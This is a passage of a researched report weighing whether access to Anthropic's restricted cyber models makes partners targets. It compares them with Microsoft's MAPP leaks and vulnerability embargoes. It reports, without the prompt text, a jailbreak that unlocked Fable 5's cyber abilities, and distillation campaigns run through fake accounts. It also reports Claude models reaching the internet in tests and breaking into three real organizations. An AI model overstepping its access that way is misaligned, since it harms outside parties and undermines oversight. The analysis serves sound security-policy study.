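| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns officials about a way around Fable's safeguards |
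| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 13 | Semafor reports suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group |
| June 15 | The Washington Post reports that the suspicion concerned a South Korean telecom company |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces that the government has relaxed the controls |

The news site Semafor was the first to report suspected Chinese access. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that the White House had imposed the export limits partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He cited one unnamed person and could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access, or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in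 its talks with the company about the limits. The White House did not immediately reply to his questions.

On the record, both sides gave another reason for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards, in Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic also thought the order was about a jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the statement did not mention China.

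The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, reviewed the report on the jailbreak and told the Washington Examiner (*Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, 2026) that the output could help someone find vulnerabilities and write test scripts that could be turned into proof-of-concept code. Whichever description is most accurate, the government had a reason to act even if no one in China had used Mythos.

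Albergotti's Semafor article, as updated on June 13, treats a Chinese-linked group's suspected access and Amazon's jailbreak as separate matters. A later article, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), attributes to Semafor the claim that the group had already used the jailbreak, which Albergotti's article does not say. The difference affects who might have been attacked. Anyone with a Fable account could have tried a jailbreak, but access to the restricted Mythos model would have had to come through a partner, a supplier or Anthropic itself.

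The Washington Post then gave a less dramatic explanation, citing two anonymous White House officials. According to the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026), which relayed the Post's report, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations due to receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, but did not identify them for several days. Officials found a South Korean telecom company with suspected ties to China among the recipients, and Anthropic revoked its access. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concluded that this company was the group in Semafor's report. If so, Anthropic had given access to an organization that the White House didn't trust, and nobody had broken in.

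That is the most likely reading, but no official has confirmed on the record that the two reports are about the same thing. Albergotti's source could have meant other access that the government has kept secret.

Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The carrier does little business in China, where it had about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024 and seven employees, but its parent, SK Group, has much larger interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom also formed a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2004 and once held about 6.6 percent of that company, a stake it sold in 2009. It still has about $17 million invested in the joint venture. According to heise's *Anthropic*, the first Trump administration restricted investment in China Unicom over alleged military ties, and the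 US telecom regulator barred it from the American network.

SK Telecom denied the allegation, saying there was no basis for linking it to China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Its two main competitors also denied involvement, and one, LG Uplus, said it had never applied for Mythos. On June 17, Anthropic signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry that named SK Telecom among its local partners. Anthropic is unlikely to have signed it if it believed SK Telecom had passed Mythos to China.

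These business ties might justify caution about admitting the company, but they are not evidence that anyone in China used the model. SK Telecom also had little time to pass anything on, since it announced its membership on June 4 and lost its access before June 12. The more worrying possibility is that someone else was already inside its network. In April 2025, the company disclosed a leak of SIM card data that affected all 23 million of its users, according to a news report among the exhibits published by the Office of the US Trade Representative. No public evidence connects that breach with Mythos, which was not yet a product, but the breach shows that at least one new partner had been a target long before it joined.

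The directive is also poor evidence of an attack. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company. It required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. The government can issue such an order because it fears what might happen, without proof that anything has. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 once the government relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the intervening two weeks working with the company to ensure that the model was aligned with US interests.

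### Copying models through ordinary accounts

There is much better evidence that Chinese AI companies want the capabilities of Anthropic's models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that used networks of proxies, fake accounts and conversations harvested from users. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A proxy relays internet traffic and hides its origin, which helps customers in China get around Anthropic's ban on using its products there.

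The labs behind these distillation campaigns used Anthropic's ordinary service and did not have to break into a partner. When a model is on general sale, setting up a fake account is much easier than carrying out an intrusion. Once a developer restricts a model, fake accounts work only if they pass the vetting, so a lab that wants the model has more reason to steal a login from someone with access. The campaigns therefore show strong demand for the models, but they don't show which route the same labs would take to reach Mythos.

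Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and distillation. Only one of its misuse cases, an instance of illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That model may have been restricted, but it might equally have been Fable 5, which anyone could buy for a few days in June and again from July.

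Mythos does not appear in the other cases, which is mildly reassuring because a criminal group with a stolen partner account would have been a striking example. But Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a full count. Anthropic also had little reason to include people like the Discord group in a publication about malicious use, since they reportedly did nothing harmful with the model.

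### Signs from security vendors

Web domains that imitate a Mythos preview also show demand for the model, though from a different group of people. These sites exploit the many people who have heard of Mythos but cannot get it. Visitors hoping to try it may hand over a password or install malware. Real partners are among the least likely to fall for this, because they already have access and know where to find it.

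Security vendors typically find lookalike domains by searching new registrations for a product's name or near misspellings of it. The number of matches doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person can register dozens of domains in an afternoon, and some belong to speculators who hope to resell them or to companies that want to keep them from scammers. A jump in registrations after April would show that Mythos had become famous. It would be a sign that attackers were concentrating on partners only if the operators sent the links specifically to partners' employees, which can't be determined from a count of registrations.

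CrowdStrike's figures on China-linked attacks against technology companies are more relevant, since several partners are technology companies. However, CrowdStrike counts only the intrusions it sees through its software on customers' machines and in its own investigations, and its analysts judge which groups were responsible. The totals can therefore rise even if attacks do not, because the company gains customers, gets better at spotting a group, or revises its judgment about who was behind an attack. CrowdStrike is also a named partner and sells protection against these attacks.

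Even a perfectly measured increase across the technology sector would not isolate the program's effect, because the sector includes thousands of companies without Mythos. A useful analysis would compare partners with similar technology companies outside the program and report what the intruders tried to take. CrowdStrike may have the data to do this for its own customers.

### Evidence about outsiders

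There is just as little evidence that attackers turned to outsiders. No public investigation describes a group that failed to breach a partner, or gave up on one, and then attacked a similar organization without access. There is also no public evidence that the attackers who exploited the flaws in Ghost and Rejetto's file server had tried a partner first.

Lindner expected smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks because they may not be able to keep up with attackers who have such tools. That could well be true, but it would not be displacement, since smaller companies would be worse off even if Project Glasswing had never existed. Attributing the harm to displacement would require showing that the attacks would otherwise have gone to the project's partners.

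Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The incidents involved a third-party evaluation environment, as the April incident had involved a third-party vendor environment. The three organizations were outside the program, but no adversary chose them, so the break-ins do not count as displaced attacks. They do show that contractors who test and handle powerful models can endanger others even when no one attacks the contractors.

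### The four claims against the record

There is some evidence that access to a restricted model makes an organization more worth attacking. A Discord group went looking for Mythos and got into it on the first day, and AI labs have run large campaigns to copy models that are easier to reach. A partner's login would be useful to both. But the Discord group got in with very little effort. Its success shows that the model has some value to curious people, and is almost no evidence about whether a criminal gang or a spy agency would spend months breaking into Cisco to get it.

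There is no good evidence either way on whether publishing members' names tells attackers something new. SK Telecom is a poor test, even though Anthropic left it out of its announcement and the carrier named itself two days later. It lost its access too soon for anyone to measure a change in attacks, and it was already a well-known target. Yoon's report on the carrier's announcement, published in the Korean newspaper Edaily, also named Samsung Electronics and SK hynix as new members. Both companies have probably interested industrial spies for so long that the effect of one more reason to attack them would be hard to detect.

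No public case supports the remaining two claims, concentration and displacement. That would be strong evidence against both if victims normally reported such attacks, but they often have reasons not to. A partner that admits to losing its Mythos credentials may embarrass itself and lose its place in the program. SK Telecom lost its access within days over a suspicion about its business ties, and other partners will have noticed. A partner that loses a list of unpatched flaws has another reason to stay silent, because announcing the theft before the patches are ready could encourage other attackers to look for the same flaws.

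Privacy law might not force companies to disclose the theft of a model login or bug report, because these contain little or no personal data. The earlier SK Telecom leak, for which South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 135 billion won (about $91.5 million), involved customer data.

Anthropic has not publicly explained how the April access ended, and it has its own reasons to say little. The Next Web pointed out that its lawsuit against the Pentagon depends partly on the argument that it rigorously controls access to its models. In June it filed to go public, and AFP had already counted the April access as the company's third security problem within a month. However, Anthropic did confirm its investigation once Bloomberg had the story, and it has published damaging reports about its own models.

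Others have an interest in making the danger sound larger. Security companies sell protection, and the anonymous officials who spoke of ties to China belonged to an administration already in a legal fight with Anthropic. Their accounts could still be accurate. But Semafor's report of Chinese access deserves less weight than the account of the April incident. Semafor relied on one unnamed person and did not name the intruder or say when or how they gained access, while the April account had a demonstration and partial confirmation from Anthropic to support it.

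The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no one has stolen program material from partners. As a rough calculation, suppose one in five such thefts would have become public by now. The chance that none had come to light would be 51 percent if three had happened and 11 percent if ten had. A few successful thefts are therefore quite possible, but a large wave looks unlikely. If half of all thefts became public, the chance that three had all stayed hidden would be only about 12 percent. The true share is unknown, but it is probably lowest for thefts by spies, who have the most to gain from Mythos and the least reason to reveal themselves.

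Failed attempts are even less visible than thefts, but if attackers are concentrating on partners and partners have improved their defenses, most attempts could be failing. Anthropic is best placed to count some of them because it can see suspicious logins across all the partners that use its service. It could publish how many partner accounts it suspends each quarter over suspected theft, without naming anyone, alongside the same figure for ordinary business accounts. Those figures would be better evidence of whether attackers are concentrating on partners than everything released since April.

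## Microsoft's early-warning program and its suspected leaks

Project Glasswing is eight months old, but Microsoft has given selected security companies secret details of flaws in its software since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). MAPP also publishes its members' names. Microsoft has investigated suspected leaks from the program at least three times. It identified and expelled a member in 2012, but it has never said whether a member was responsible for the suspected leaks in 2021 or 2025.

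### How the program works

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Before the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), criminals and security researchers waited for the patches and then raced to work out what they fixed, according to a 2021 Bloomberg article on TechCentral. MAPP tells makers of antivirus and similar products about flaws early, so they can prepare updates that block attacks on Microsoft's customers until those customers install the patch.

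Under Microsoft's current rules, a member must sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, sign a non-disclosure agreement and show that it can keep the data safe. It may not sell attack tools, even for penetration testing. Members receive technical details of the flaws and sometimes proof-of-concept code, which triggers a flaw to demonstrate it. Security companies can use this code to test their protections, but attackers can adapt it into an exploit. Members must report on the protections they built both 10 and 30 days after each Patch Tuesday.

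How early a member hears about a flaw depends on its level:

| Level | Notice before the patch | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | New members, and any member with a legal duty to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Members with a good record and no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share data about threats |
| Validate | Not published, but two weeks in 2025 | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance |

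Microsoft's rules are inconsistent about whether new members without a reporting duty start at six hours or 24. The six-hour level is a recent addition. An earlier version of the rules had three levels and gave even the lowest 24 hours.

Microsoft calls MAPP a public program. The earlier rules required applicants to let Microsoft name them on its website, which still lists the members. But the list doesn't show each member's level, and in 2021 the journalist Ryan Naraine complained that the program was very secretive about who belonged to the top level (Security Conversations' *Microsoft should suspend (then rethink) MAPP* (2021)). An attacker who wanted the earliest notices would know which companies were in MAPP but have to guess which to break into.

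The program had 81 members in 2021. By 2025 it had about 100, at least 19 of them Chinese, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Little public evidence shows how much MAPP helps. About two years after the launch, Microsoft cited a report from the security company Sourcefire that MAPP cut the risk of attack by more than 75 percent in some cases. Microsoft chose that example to promote the program, and it doesn't show the average benefit.

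### The 2012 leak

On March 13, 2012, Microsoft patched a critical flaw, CVE-2012-0002, in the Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets people control a Windows computer remotely. Two days later, Microsoft learned that proof-of-concept code for the flaw had become public. The code could crash an unpatched machine but not take it over. Yunsun Wee, a director at Microsoft, wrote that the code's details appeared to match what the company had given MAPP members (Wee (2012), in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*).

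The contents of the public code were better evidence of a leak than its timing. The researcher who found the flaw had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them on to the software's maker. ZDI denied leaking it. According to SecurityWeek, the public code contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, so at least part of it had come from material Microsoft had handled.

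On May 3, 2012, Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, from the program for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. The removal notice (Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*) doesn't name the flaw. A Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal (2025) mentions a major vulnerability in Windows. TechCentral refers only to "a Microsoft product" and adds that a researcher found that DPTech had leaked evidence of the flaw to Chinese hackers. It was almost certainly the Remote Desktop flaw, because Microsoft had announced in March that it was investigating that leak.

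According to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*, Microsoft would not say how it had identified DPTech or what DPTech had done with the data. DPTech may have passed on the material deliberately, or one employee may have been careless. The public code appeared after the patch, so it endangered only people who had not yet installed the update, but anyone who received the details before the patch would have had a zero-day.

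### The 2021 Exchange attacks

In early 2021, Microsoft planned to patch four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, on March 9. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) published a timeline of the attacks, which can be compared with separate news reports of Microsoft's notices to MAPP members.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 3 | Earliest attack traffic that the security firm Volexity later found |
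| January 5 | A researcher at the security firm DEVCORE reports flaws to Microsoft |
| About February 18 | Microsoft tells top-level MAPP members about a critical flaw |
| February 23 | Microsoft sends proof-of-concept code to some members |
| February 26–27 | Targeted attacks turn into a scan of the whole internet |
| March 2 | Microsoft releases the patches a week early |

The attacks started more than six weeks before the first reported notice to MAPP members, so a leak from the program cannot explain how they began, though it could explain why they suddenly spread. The mass scan began three days after Microsoft sent out the code, and some of the attackers' later tools resembled that code, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in SecurityWeek's *WSJ*. TechCentral's anonymous sources said Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies. Four members said they had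 given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, in some cases at Microsoft's request.

The computer scientist Nick Weaver, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, pointed out that the attackers either knew or guessed that their exploits would soon be worthless. A group that expects a patch within days has little reason to stay quiet and may as well break into every server it can reach. The attackers could have guessed that a patch was coming without seeing a MAPP notice.

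The resemblance between the tools is harder to explain without a leak, but it doesn't identify who leaked. DEVCORE had also given Microsoft an exploit, and KrebsOnSecurity notes reports that Microsoft was investigating how attackers came to use it. They could have got it from DEVCORE, Microsoft or a MAPP member. *Hackers Rushed in as Microsoft Raced to Avert Mass Cyber-Attack* (Dissent, 2021) quotes a Bloomberg article whose sources also mentioned Microsoft's government partners and other researchers. The sources said that any leak might have been part of a separate security breach. Gizmodo reported that Microsoft saw "no indications" that the leak had come from inside the company.

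Microsoft never publicly named a culprit, but the case led to calls for reform. Naraine wanted Microsoft to suspend the top two levels immediately. Ben Hawkes, of Google's Project Zero, argued that MAPP was helping attackers more than defenders. Katie Moussouris suggested going back to the original 24 hours' notice for everyone. Microsoft considered sharing less with some members or adding watermarks, which are hidden differences in the code that could help trace a leaked copy. It had used watermarks before, though it is unclear whether the February notices contained any. Four years later, some members were still getting two weeks' notice.

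### The 2025 SharePoint attacks

In May 2025, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese cybersecurity firm Viettel, won $100,000 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin for breaking into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft prepared a patch for July 8. Dustin Childs of ZDI, which runs the contest, told Reuters that MAPP members had received notices on June 24, July 3 and July 7 (Babu, in *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*). Those dates are 14, 5 and 1 days before the patch, which matches the three levels MAPP had at the time.

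Attackers were trying to exploit the flaws as early as July 7, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group that it believed was based in China. The July 8 patch did not fully fix the flaws, and the attacks spread. Claims Journal reported that the attacks breached more than 400 agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

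Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the notices to build the exploits. The timing supports this, but less strongly than it may seem. If the attackers had found the flaws on their own and were equally likely to begin on any of the roughly 53 days between the contest and the patch, the chance of their beginning on July 7 would be about 2 percent. If someone had leaked the June 24 notice, the attackers could have begun on any of 14 days, and the chance would be about 7 percent. On these assumptions, the date is about four times as likely if there was a leak. An estimate of the chance of a leak that stood at 10 percent before the date was known would rise to about 30 percent, and an estimate of 25 percent would rise to about 56 percent.

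The factor of four could be too low or too high. It is too low if the leak was of the July 3 notice, because the attackers then had only five days to begin, and the factor rises to about eleven. It could be too high because the contest had made it clear that Microsoft would have to fix SharePoint, and Patch Tuesday dates are public. An attacker who already had an exploit might have rushed to use it just before a likely patch date, which would make a July 7 start less surprising without a leak.

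The date of the first SharePoint attempts is also uncertain. Microsoft wrote that its analysis "suggests" attempts on July 7, and Rapid7's *ToolShell Exploitation Threat Report* gives the same date for the first attempts, but earlier ones may have gone unnoticed. In the Exchange case, Volexity first noticed attacks on January 6 and only later found traffic from January 3. If someone finds SharePoint attacks from before June 24, a MAPP leak could not explain how the attacks started.

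The contest also showed attackers that someone had found a way into SharePoint, even though the details stayed private. Skilled hackers could have searched the same software and found the same flaws. The details could also have leaked from Viettel, ZDI or Microsoft before any MAPP member received them. No public evidence shows such a leak, but Childs was not a neutral witness, because his own organization had handled the flaw.

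Experts told The Wire China that it was highly unusual for several groups to attack at once, and took this as a sign of a leak. The timing does suggest a common source, but that source need not have been MAPP, since one group could have found the flaws and shared them. Leaked chat logs from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, show executives discussing whether they could get details of a vulnerability from China's Ministry of Public Security. If the ministry hands out such information, a flaw that one group found could quickly reach the others.

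Childs also told The Register that "a leak happened here somewhere", because the exploit got around the patch that Microsoft released on July 8 (Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*). This would be strong evidence if attackers were already bypassing the patch on July 7, before they could have seen it. But Microsoft reported only attempts on the original flaws that day. In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, Childs puts the bypass just after the patch came out, when attackers could have found it by studying the patch.

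A MAPP leak is still a plausible explanation, and perhaps the most likely single one. If there was a leak, it probably came from one of the earlier notices, because a leak of the July 7 notice would have left at most a day for several groups to get the information and start attacking. Only members at the higher levels received the earlier notices, and it is not publicly known whether any Chinese company was among them.

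Microsoft has not published its findings. A spokesman, David Cuddy, said in August 2025 that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The company declined to tell Reuters how far the investigation had got (Satter, in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*). Microsoft's decision to restrict Chinese members' access is weak evidence that a leak occurred, because a cautious company would restrict access on suspicion alone. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gave the decision more weight, arguing in a policy brief that it appeared to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP data to hackers (FDD (2025)).

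### China's reporting rule

A Chinese member may have to share what it knows with the government even if it wants to keep Microsoft's secrets. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires industry to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery, according to The Wire China. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the American security company SentinelOne, found that China's foreign intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, can see the reports.

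If the rule covers flaws that a company learns about from Microsoft, the length of the notice matters a great deal. For the SharePoint flaws, the deadlines would have been:

| Notice to members | Report due in China | Compared with the July 8 patch |
|---|---|---|
| June 24 | June 26 | 12 days before |
| July 3 | July 5 | 3 days before |
| July 7 | July 9 | 1 day after |

With one day's notice, a company could obey the rule and still keep the flaw secret until the patch was out, but not with two weeks' notice. However, The Wire China and Claims Journal both describe a duty to report flaws that a company discovers or identifies, and it isn't obvious that this includes flaws it reads about in a confidential notice. No public evidence shows that any member reported the SharePoint flaws to the ministry.

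Flaws that Microsoft shares could also reach the Chinese government less formally, through a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security. Twelve of the 19 Chinese members of Microsoft's program that The Wire China counted were "technical support units" for the database. Ten of the twelve were in the top tier, where companies must submit at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones. A company trying to meet that quota may be tempted to submit a flaw it learned about from Microsoft.

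Some evidence suggests that the state uses such reports for attacks. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry had probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them. In 2022, Microsoft noted that Chinese groups had exploited more zero-days since the reporting rule took effect. The rule cannot explain the MAPP cases, though, because it took effect in September 2021, months after the Exchange attacks and nine years after the DPTech leak.

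### What Microsoft changed

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", Cuddy told Bloomberg. It announced the change in August. These members would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Because the restriction is based on reporting laws, it would also apply to members in any other country that adopted a similar rule.

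Under the current MAPP rules, which are slightly less restrictive, these members receive general information six hours before the patch but still no proof-of-concept code. Applicants must disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to others. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, remain on Microsoft's published list of members.

Expelling every Chinese member would also have drawbacks. These members' customers in China use Microsoft's software and need protection too. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese members gives the United States more insight into what China can do. Microsoft has removed companies that the US government penalized, including Huawei in 2019, Qihoo 360 in 2020 and the Russian company Positive Technologies in 2021. It could remove them without having to prove that any of them had leaked MAPP data.

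Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, published in November 2026, warns that attackers can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit within hours. Six hours may therefore be enough time to prepare an attack, and withholding proof-of-concept code probably slows attackers less than it did in 2025. But a leak six hours before the patch gives them little they couldn't soon learn from the patch itself, and 38 percent of critical Patch Tuesday exposures stay unpatched for more than five days anyway. A leak from a member with five days' or two weeks' notice would be much worse, and the new restrictions do nothing to prevent one from a company in a country without a reporting law.

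### How far the comparison goes

MAPP shows that advance knowledge of flaws is hard to contain. In 2012, a member broke its agreement. In 2021 and 2025, the main suspicion was that members had passed information on, willingly or under pressure. There is no public evidence that hackers in any of these cases picked a company off Microsoft's list and broke into it to get the notices, so the cases don't show that being on a public list attracts attacks.

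They may have done so without anyone outside finding out. Naraine warned in 2021 that states could hack security companies or plant people in their teams. If a spy copied a notice from a member's network, outsiders would see only that attackers had learned about the flaw early, as if the member had leaked it. But a government that can order or ask a company to hand over information has little need to break in.

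MAPP has published its members' names for years without a known break-in of this kind, but this is only mildly reassuring for Project Glasswing. A MAPP notice loses much of its value within two weeks, when the patch comes out, while a Glasswing partner's records of unpatched flaws may stay useful to an attacker for months. The partner's login could also help the attacker find new flaws.

A company can revoke a login, but it can't take back a leaked notice or bug reports that a partner has saved. In 2021, the only thing Microsoft could do for its customers was release the patches early. MAPP is therefore a better guide to the risk of sharing bug reports than to the risk of sharing the model.

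Glasswing partners also have more reason to be careful than MAPP members. They mostly search their own software for flaws, so a leak would put their own products and customers at risk. A MAPP member that leaks a flaw in Exchange may lose its membership, but most of the harm falls on Microsoft and its customers. The six firms that check Anthropic's open-source findings are more like MAPP members, because they hold details of flaws in software that other people maintain.

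## Embargo leaks and thefts of unpatched vulnerability records

MAPP runs on contracts and a fixed monthly schedule, but many other embargoes rest on looser agreements among companies, volunteers and researchers. Several well-known embargoes ended early, usually because someone else worked out the flaw. Attackers have also broken into software makers' databases of unpatched flaws, and these break-ins more closely resemble the danger a Glasswing partner faces.

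### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Attackers could use it to read protected information without leaving a trace. Google found it first, and an investigation in the Illawarra Mercury showed that the news then spread unevenly.

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 21 | Google has found the flaw and writes a patch |
| March 31 | The internet company CloudFlare patches its servers |
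| April 1 | Google tells OpenSSL, adding that it has already told "some infrastructure providers" |
| April 3 | The Finnish security company Codenomicon finds the same flaw |
| April 4 | Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, patches its servers |
| April 6–7 | OpenSSL tells the Linux company Red Hat, which warns other makers of Linux-like systems |
| April 7 | OpenSSL learns of the Finnish discovery and publishes |

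Google wouldn't say whom it had told. Facebook, Akamai, CloudFlare and a few operating system makers are known to have had early warning. Amazon Web Services and Cisco, both now Glasswing partners, had no early warning. Yahoo didn't either, and some of its services stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours after publication.

No one is known to have leaked the flaw. Eronen (2014), who worked at Finland's national cybersecurity center, writes in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* that Codenomicon found it while adding features to its testing tools and told only the center. According to a message that Perez (2014) quotes in the same discussion, the plan had been to keep the flaw secret until April 9. OpenSSL apparently dropped the plan because, if two groups had found the flaw, criminals might have found it too.

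Early warnings about Heartbleed spread through personal and business connections, so attackers had no list of recipients to consult. There were signs that someone had exploited the bug in November 2013, but that was months before Google is known to have found it.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were processor design flaws that let a malicious program read other programs' memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Researchers at Google and elsewhere found them independently, and chipmakers learned of them in June 2017. The first round of notices went to fewer than ten companies, according to a letter from US lawmakers quoted in Defense Daily. Google usually gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw, but this time it agreed to extend the deadline to January 9, 2018, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

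The chip flaws became public six days before the embargo was due to end. Fixing them required changes to the Linux kernel, whose developers work in public. Willison (2018), in *14th January 2018*, quotes one observer who noticed that a change "has all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure". Google released the details on January 3, after The Register published a story, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*.

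A team at Graz University of Technology had also found the problem independently. It finished a working exploit on December 3 and emailed Intel, which replied nine days later that it already knew (The Verge, *Keeping Spectre Secret*, 2018). Both Heartbleed and the processor flaws thus had a second discoverer during the embargo. The same may happen to Mythos's findings once other companies have similarly capable models.

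Companies told about a flaw under embargo may also pass it to their governments. Chipmakers told several Chinese companies, including Huawei, about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws during the embargo, while the US government learned of them only on publication. *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (Defense One, 2018) reports that witnesses at a Senate hearing thought the companies had probably informed the Chinese government. The witnesses were judging from how such companies behave, and the article mentions no evidence that anyone used the flaws before January. As with MAPP, the concern was that recipients had shared the information, not that spies had stolen it.

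Keeping the circle small harmed organizations outside it and their users. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, couldn't tell their users when patches would be ready. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures for 30 years, got no advance notice. One of its analysts told the Senate that the center would have informed more organizations, even though each additional recipient makes an early leak more likely (Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*).

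### How often embargoes leak

Patrick Gray, who hosts a security podcast, said after Heartbleed that groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves". Manion, by contrast, knew of only "a few" leaks by organizations his center had notified, out of tens of thousands of cases.

If "a few" means five and "tens of thousands" means 20,000, that is one known leak per 4,000 cases. Heartbleed and Meltdown are famous partly because their embargoes failed, so they make failure look more common than it is. But most disclosures involve one researcher and one software maker, while Gray was talking about larger groups such as MAPP. Manion could also count only the leaks that became known.

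### The linux-distros list

The organizations that package Linux for users share a private mailing list, linux-distros, for flaws that many of them need to fix. Its rules are much stricter than the arrangements for Heartbleed or Meltdown. According to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, an embargo can last at most 14 days, and preferably fewer than seven. Members may share a report only with colleagues who need it to fix the flaw, and may not even hint at it to anyone else. They must report and investigate any leak.

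The list also publishes its members' names. Applicants have to justify their request on a public mailing list, so an attacker can find out which organizations get early notice and sometimes which employee asked for it. No attacker is known to have used this information to choose a victim. The short embargo may be one reason, since anything a thief copied would usually be public within two weeks.

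In May 2026, an embargo on the linux-distros list lasted less than a day. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found two flaws, together called Dirty Frag, that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine running any major version of Linux. He reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on April 29 and 30 and sent patches to a mailing list for kernel developers, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On May 7 he sent linux-distros the details and a working exploit. The embargo was to last five days, according to a timeline quoted in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*.

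That same day, someone else published an exploit for one of the two flaws. Kim then released everything, with the distributors' agreement, and the distributors had to rush out fixes. Nobody has publicly identified the person who published the exploit, according to The Record.

The other person seems more likely to have studied Kim's patches, which were already on the developers' list, or to have found the flaw independently, than to have used a leak from linux-distros. The timing makes a leak look possible, but a leaker would have had both flaws and Kim's complete exploit, and this person published only one flaw. If there was no leak, Dirty Frag became public much as Meltdown did.

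### When a rumor is enough

AI models can make an embargo harder to keep, because an attacker may need only a hint to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew roughly what an unpublished flaw was about. His AI agents found it from that alone, well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison commented that open-source embargoes don't seem compatible with discovery this fast.

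The same ability also makes stolen records less valuable, because an attacker with a capable model can search for flaws directly and has less reason to spend months breaking into a company to steal a list of them. Stolen records would still save time and computing costs, and point to flaws that a weaker model might miss. But as strong models spread, a partner's records probably add less to its value as a target.

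By early December 2026, no one had publicly reported the theft or leak of a collection of AI-found vulnerabilities. This isn't surprising. At Manion's rough rate of one known leak in 4,000 cases, the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November would lead to only one or two known leaks. There would be a 28 percent chance of none, even if the maintainers were no more careful than the organizations Manion dealt with.

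### Thefts from bug databases

A software maker's internal vulnerability database may hold hundreds of flaws, while an embargo notice usually covers one or a few. Attackers have accessed such internal records at Microsoft, Mozilla and F5.

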